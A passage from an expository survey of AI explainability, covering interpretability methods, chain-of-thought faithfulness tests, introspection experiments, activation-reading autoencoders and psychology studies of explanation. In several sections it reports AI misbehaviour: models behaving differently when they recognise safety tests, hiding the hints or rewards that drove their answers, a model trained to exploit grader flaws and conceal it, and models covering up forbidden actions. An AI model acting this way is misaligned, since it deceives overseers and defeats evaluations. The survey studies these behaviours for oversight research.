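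By the definition of explanatory faithfulness alone, the best explanation would be a copy of the network, which matches every activation exactly. So something else has to favour explanations that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Several have a formula:

- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built to explain.
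- Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data.
- Simplicity can be the number of entities it mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.

For example, suppose a circuit predicts the model's answers on every prompt but one, and a researcher adds a special rule for that prompt. If the rule raises the logarithm of accuracy by 4 bits but takes 10 bits to state, the explanation is worse by this measure. Other virtues, such as appealing to general laws about networks, are harder to calculate.

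The virtues can conflict. The counting rule is simpler than the lender's formula, but the formula is more fruitful because it still works when the passing score changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put both simplicity and fruitfulness among the most important virtues, so their list doesn't settle which explanation to prefer. They consider compact proofs the most promising current method. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network reaches some minimum accuracy, with less work than checking every input. This is possible only if the explanation captures real structure.

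Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network has a single ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, challenge the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network. They quote the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints" from Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and reply that biologists study organs, cells and ion channels without treating one level as the real one. On their view, feature splitting may not be a fault. A single "Texas" feature might be better for predicting which capital the model will name, and several narrower ones for predicting what it says about Texan law.

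They give this as one reason why the field needs philosophers. Another is that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern of activations and for what it represents. In the Dallas study, the pattern is what researchers can inhibit, and the content is Texas. The California swap shows that the pattern controls which capital the model names, but not whether the content is the state, the word "Texas" or something like "places governed from Austin". With a theory of what makes a pattern represent one thing and not another, researchers would know which further prompts to try. Williams and colleagues add that researchers must decide what counts as deception before they can look for it in a model's activations. The paper's examples don't rule out that researchers could clarify these concepts themselves, but they suggest that ignoring philosophers' existing work would waste time.

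### Several circuits, random networks and simple rivals

The disagreement about whether a network has one true explanation also arises in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research groups analysed the same network, trained on a task from algebra, and proposed contradictory mechanisms. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested systematically for multiple explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network.

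Pluralists can accept some of this, since different descriptions of a network can be compatible, as the counting and point-adding descriptions of the lender's decisions are. But two contradictory accounts of a mechanism can't both be right. In the algebra case, Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, found that both accounts were incomplete and gave a fuller one, which they used to prove useful minimums for accuracy. So further evidence can sometimes settle such a dispute, although these networks were far smaller than a chatbot.

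Another objection is that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights also produce features that are easy to label. Researchers often can't tell these from a trained model's features using the usual summary scores, possibly because text has a structure that a random network partly preserves. For example, a feature can respond to a particular word even if the language model has had no training. An easily labelled feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, and researchers can identify them better by using a random network as a control, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. Researchers also couldn't repeat the California swap on an untrained model, because it can't name capitals.

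Simpler methods have also outperformed features at controlling models. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of making a language model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered activations, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Sparse autoencoders were also worse at detecting a concept than a method based on the difference between average activations with and without it.

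A defender can fairly answer the comparison with prompts by saying that steering is not explanation, since a prompt may control a model very well without showing how it works. This answer is less convincing when a feature's label implies that strengthening the feature will have some effect and the effect doesn't occur, because the explanation then led to a false prediction.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

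Results like these led Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to change its plans. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they learned little from these measures, because nobody knew how accurate the rebuilt activations had to be to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. Using sparse autoencoders to make a model forget dangerous knowledge gave similarly poor results.

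The team therefore gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress on a real safety problem, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model no longer misbehaved at all in Anthropic's safety tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though the researchers had no full account of how the model recognised a test.

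Nanda and colleagues accept that work of this kind is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they don't claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports the change, warns that a team optimising for a proxy task may drift from the goal the task stands for. Another reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Practical tests can show that a method works, but a team that stops there may never find the reason, which an explanation is supposed to give.

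### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 the ambitious programme got unexpected support from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to find the original examples of superposition at OpenAI. Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. It attributes the unreadable last layer of the image network InceptionV1 to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. When Cammarata trained versions with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

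The cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures have such an explanation. A neuron learns one thing and then extends to related ones, as when a language model's neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of cases had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata admits that the new figures depend on what one counts as a single job.

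Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with more systematic tests on another Qwen model. On each run they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its main layers, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

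The response was mixed. Nanda disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict. Someone could know what each of a million neurons responds to and still lack a short, understandable account of how they combine to produce a paragraph. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network's own parts without first training a second network, which would remove a source of error, but they would still have to explain how the parts work together.

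Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) independently tested whether single neurons from open models are useful for safety tasks, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training. On these tasks, neurons are a serious alternative to autoencoders and need no extra training, but they don't consistently beat the simplest trained classifier.

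Autoencoders remain in use. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other uninteresting details. A version that averages over a whole turn of the conversation produces far fewer. A model acting as judge rated its features the better full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less reliable for identifying which turn they came from (74% against 95%).

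In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team also announced a change of direction. Its long-term goal had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe fully how those components work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. The team may not need a complete circuit for this. If an investigator can show that removing one internal state would have prevented the action, that explains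 part of what happened, even if nobody yet knows how the model came to be in that state.

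## Experiments on models' explanations of themselves

The simplest way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. Suppose Ben's lender replaces its formula with a chatbot that reads his application and writes "refuse". The chatbot could explain itself in three ways. It could give a reason afterwards, when Ben asks. It could write out its reasoning before it decides, which researchers call a chain of thought. Or it could report on its own internal state, such as that it was comparing him with another applicant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also treats reasons and chains of thought as separate forms of explanation.

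All three can be plausible without being faithful. A reason given afterwards may only resemble what a person would write, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Reasoning written beforehand can affect the decision, because the chatbot reads its own text, but the chatbot can also reach the decision from the application without using that text. The training data contain many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts, and a chatbot can imitate these whether or not it has any access to its activations.

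### How Claude adds two numbers

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku links Dallas to Austin also asked it to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is somewhere near 92. The other found only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

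When the researchers asked Claude how it had got this answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They think Claude learned to add and to describe addition by different processes. Training gave it whatever weights produced correct sums, and separately taught it to imitate people's explanations. The description is partly right, since 6 + 9 does determine the last digit, but the graph shows a rough estimate instead of a carried 1.

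Written reasoning can go wrong in a similar way. In another problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved its cosine value away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning led to the new number. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

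### Planting a hint

Attribution graphs take a lot of work, so most studies of written reasoning use an easier test. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that models often followed such hints without mentioning them.

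In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, made a model use hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

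Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions with six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young judged these cases by two methods. The first accepted any phrase that referred to the hint, such as "the professor believes", and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The second had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

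| What the hint told the model | Mentioned, by phrases and panel | Mentioned, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

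The gap is especially large for the professor hint. A model could write "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argue for B, which mentions the hint but implies that it made no difference. Whether that counts as faithful depends on what one wants from the explanation. Across all hints, the rate was 82.6% by the first method and 69.7% by the second.

By the stricter method, models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model. Rates from these studies are therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they don't measure how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

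Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and nobody asked what influenced them, but either way the user gets no warning of the hint's influence.

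A model's activations can reveal the use of a hint before the model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers used these early activations to predict hint use as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to locate where the written reasoning departs from the model's computation. At each word of the reasoning, they translate the activity of successive layers into words, then train a classifier on the resulting traces.

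### Editing the reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning but keeps the question the same. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot from task to task. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the answer didn't depend on it. If the answer changes, the reasoning affected it, but may still misdescribe why the model favoured that answer. Claude's invented cosine is an example, since the rest of the calculation used it.

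*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires faithful reasoning to be sufficient, complete and necessary. Reasoning can be sufficient but unnecessary if it accompanies the answer without causing it. It can also be necessary but incomplete if it leaves out something in the prompt that influenced the answer without passing through the reasoning text.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many units and layers, so any short text about it must leave things out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the same cases. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots,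 which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. So some of the reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful did affect the answer.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

- the direct effect is *p*(hint, original reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning);
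- the indirect effect is *p*(no hint, reasoning written after the hint) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning).

For example, suppose *p* is 10% with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 30% with the hint alone and 25% with the new reasoning alone. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 15. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three models on every task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the models' answers. But the models could have made up a case for the professor's answer, so the result doesn't show that the stated reasons made them favour it.

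Their remaining argument is that models mention the hint if they get more attempts. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentioned it. This chance reached almost 0.9 for one model with the professor hint and 16 samples, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose for hints in tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. However, this measure can never fall as *k* grows, and a model that mentions the hint in one sample out of ten scores above 0.8 with 16 samples, even though a user who reads one chain of thought would see no mention of it nine times out of ten.

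Whether leaving out a cause makes an explanation unfaithful depends on the question being answered. Suppose a chatbot would approve Ben's loan application, but refuses it when his file contains a note that the branch manager would refuse him. The chatbot's explanation mentions only his missed payments. If Ben asks which facts in his record count against him, that explanation may be true but incomplete. If he asks why he was refused when the same application without the note would have succeeded, the missed payments are the wrong answer, because they are the same in both cases. Hint tests all involve this second kind of question, since they compare a model's answers with and without a hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint from an explanation doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but someone checking for improper influence still needs to know about the hint.

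### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the predictor gets the input and the explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where the predictor sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. If the chatbot tells Ben that he was refused for lack of savings, a reader should predict that the same application with savings would be approved.

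*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how much more accurately people and language models predict a model's behavior when they see its explanation than when they don't. A gain near zero doesn't always mean that the explanation is poor, since the predictor may already have known what to expect.

Studies disagree about whether a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict what it will answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped for every model tested, on questions such as whether a patient with slightly different measurements has heart disease. It concludes that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from the explanations of two Qwen models, one of them very large, with five predictors ranging from a small open model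 to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the results may differ because the two studies used different kinds of task.

Even a large gain would be evidence only about what the model does. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would easily pass this test, because anyone who follows it will predict Claude's answer whenever that answer is correct.

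### Injecting a thought

To check a model's report of an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem by adding known patterns to a model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To get the pattern for "bread", for instance, one records the model's activations when someone asks about bread and subtracts the average for other words.

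When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own words. The injections didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

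In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to say an out-of-place word and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the word's pattern into the activations from before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason why it had come to mind. The claim of intent therefore depended on the model's internal state before the reply.

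Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, so they think the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into one.

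Further training can improve such reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to report injected concepts, and it correctly named some that hadn't appeared in its training. But an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model that detects one may still be unable to report which of its ordinary states led it to refuse a loan.

### Training another model to read activations

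Researchers can give a model's activations to a second model instead of relying on the first model's own report. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. The training combined questions whose answers the researchers knew from the original text, classification tasks, and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from. They tested an oracle on a model they had trained to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle could name the word from that model's activations.

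*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer correctly as any reader could, which reveals nothing about how the model used the text. A question's wording can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question moved their own oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

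Their natural language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z* of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to reproduce *h*.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖². The verbalizer earns a higher reward when its description leads to a closer copy.

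The score is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is an exact match. Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so both copies were first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could, for example, develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

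The verbalizer could also score well by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives 12 consecutive activations, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, without a description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The standard version quotes much less (2.8 tokens), and according to the paper, quoting is not a major problem at present. But a description can score well without showing anything about what the model does with the text.

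Many details in the descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. They could check these statements against the text, but they had no such check for statements about what the model believed or intended.

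The researchers edited the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations and observed how the model's behaviour changed. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much as models in hint tests leave out the hint. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description identified a state that affected the answer, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and didn't seem to recur on the public version of the model.

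*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more general objection in its title. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede part of it, acknowledging that their method describes what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm that produces or uses it. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain. For 36 + 59, the method might reveal a rough estimate near 92, but researchers would still need something like an attribution graph to find out how the model combines that estimate with the last digit.

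### Causes that nobody has thought of

A hint test can only detect the influence the researcher planted. Even if the reasoning mentions every hint, it could still leave out the influence of the user's spelling, the order of the documents or anything else nobody varied. A prediction test has the same limit, since it covers only the changes someone tries.

An autoencoder can reveal things nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the message contained any obvious clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised tests without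 mentioning it. They flagged this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if the descriptions track a real state. But it was 4% even for ordinary coding sessions, and it doesn't measure how sure Claude was that it was being tested.

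A description that doesn't mention a cause is much weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. An autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the network often mentioned those flaws as a general phenomenon. One that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive for them. An auditor who had read only the later layer would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

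## Psychological experiments on what people accept as an explanation

A chatbot's explanation of why an application was refused can omit the real cause and still convince the applicant. Psychologists have studied what makes explanations convincing since the 1970s, at first without any AI. They measure whether people accept a reason, how highly they rate it, or how well they think they understand something afterwards. All of these measure people's reactions, so they can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the real cause.

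### Reasons that add nothing

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, interrupted 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer.

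| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script in which any reason will do, unless the request is demanding enough to make them think. But the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and the effect of the empty reason was that 14 people agreed instead of 9. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two later studies, with 42 and 96 people, that failed to replicate the result. In the same series, people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the reason's content. Even if the original pattern is real, the empty reason had no effect when the favour was large, and Ben's case is more like that one because his loan matters a lot to him.

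In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate how satisfying they found explanations of 18 psychological findings. Each finding came with either a good explanation, which supplied a mechanism, or a bad one, which only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain areas in a way that added nothing to the argument. The 81 people with no training in neuroscience gave the bad explanations an average of −0.73 without the brain information and 0.16 with it, on a scale from −3 to 3. Their ratings of the good explanations hardly changed. The brain information also swayed students in a neuroscience class, but not experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was included.

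In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people. People with less expertise again rated explanations higher when they included brain information, though there was no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In the classroom experiment, 887 students rated a single item from the original study, and they rated the good explanation higher without the brain information (0.83 against 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2). Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect seems real, but it is small and depends on the example.

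A related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing, has held up less well. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for it, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failures to replicate the original result. Saliency maps also lay colours over a picture, so one shouldn't assume that people believe an explanation just because it comes with an image.

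### Overestimating one's own understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated their understanding of how 48 items work.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
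4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how things work. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Similarly, someone who has learned that savings help a loan applicant might feel they know how the lender's model works.

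The fall in ratings has replicated, but its cause is less certain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people rate their knowledge of several things, explain one of them, and then rate them all again. People who tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Part of the fall may therefore be a general loss of confidence, rather than the discovery of specific gaps in knowledge, which is the usual account. People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves, so two of the three experiments included a control group that explained nothing. The effect remained, although more people seem to have dropped out of the group that had to explain.

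### One cause or several

In 2007, Tania Lombrozo tested whether people prefer simple explanations, using an imaginary alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, while two other diseases could cause one each. Without any other information, people preferred the single disease. This is sensible if all the diseases are equally rare, because having two at once is less likely than having one.

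Lombrozo then tested cases in which the simpler explanation was less likely. Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, and each of the other two independently affects one in 20. One alien in 400 then has both of those diseases, so the two-disease explanation is two and a half times as likely. People needed disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence before they gave up the simpler explanation. Those who chose a simple but improbable explanation also tended to overestimate how common its disease was. However, people could overcome the preference for simplicity when the evidence for two diseases was unambiguous.

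Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an uninformative label. But the tasks differed. Lombrozo's participants chose between rival diagnoses that each accounted for all the symptoms, whereas someone rating a single explanation of a complicated event may reasonably think that one cause is too few. The shortest explanation is therefore not always the most satisfying, so brevity alone doesn't justify a method that always lists three inputs.

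### Reasons people give for their own choices

People often complain that a chatbot's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised the same doubt about people in 1977. In one study, they had 52 shoppers judge which of four pairs of stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

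Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with shared ideas about what usually causes what, instead of observing the cause in themselves. In one study, participants judged a job applicant from a file, and the researchers varied facts such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. For most of the judgements, what participants said about each fact's influence had little relation to its actual influence, but agreed closely with the guesses of outsiders who hadn't made the judgement. A loan officer who explains a decision might also be relying on shared ideas about causes.

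Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the stocking result may not show a false report. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. Position would then have affected their choice through their comparisons of quality, and "it was the best quality" would have been an honest account of those comparisons. The same distinction separates incomplete from unfaithful reasoning in language models.

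In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When asked to explain their choice, some cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been the reason for it. The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for choices they didn't make, but it doesn't show how often they misreport the reasons for important decisions.

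### What Ben would want to hear

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller's complaint was that researchers in XAI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The review became the standard reference on the subject, and it has four main conclusions:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative.
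- They are selective. People rarely want every cause, and pick one or two by criteria such as how unusual a cause was.
- They are social. An explainer fits the explanation to what the hearer already believes, as in a conversation.
- They are seldom about probabilities. A statistical generalisation usually satisfies people less than a cause, unless it comes with a cause of its own.

The last conclusion is about what an explanation should mention, but likelihood still matters to whether the explanation is true. The review drew mainly on research into how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour, so experiments with AI systems still have to test whether its conclusions hold for explanations of AI.

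Applied to Ben, they suggest how he might react to five things the lender could tell him.

| Statement | Is it true of the model? | Likely appeal to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann has the same income, but you missed payments and she didn't." | Yes | High if he is comparing himself with Ann |
| "You had neither a clean record nor savings." | Yes | Lower if he wants one reason; higher if he wants the full one |
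| "Most past borrowers like you defaulted." | It describes the data, not the decision rule | Low, because it names no cause |
| "Your application did not meet our criteria." | Yes, but it adds nothing to the refusal | Low, given what is at stake |
| "We don't lend to people who have missed payments." | No | High, because it is short and familiar |

A satisfying explanation can most easily mislead through the cause it selects. If most applicants have no savings but nearly all have clean records, Ben's missed payments are the unusual fact, and people will tend to pick them as the cause of his refusal. But the formula doesn't depend on how unusual a fact is, and Ben would also have got the loan if he had had savings.

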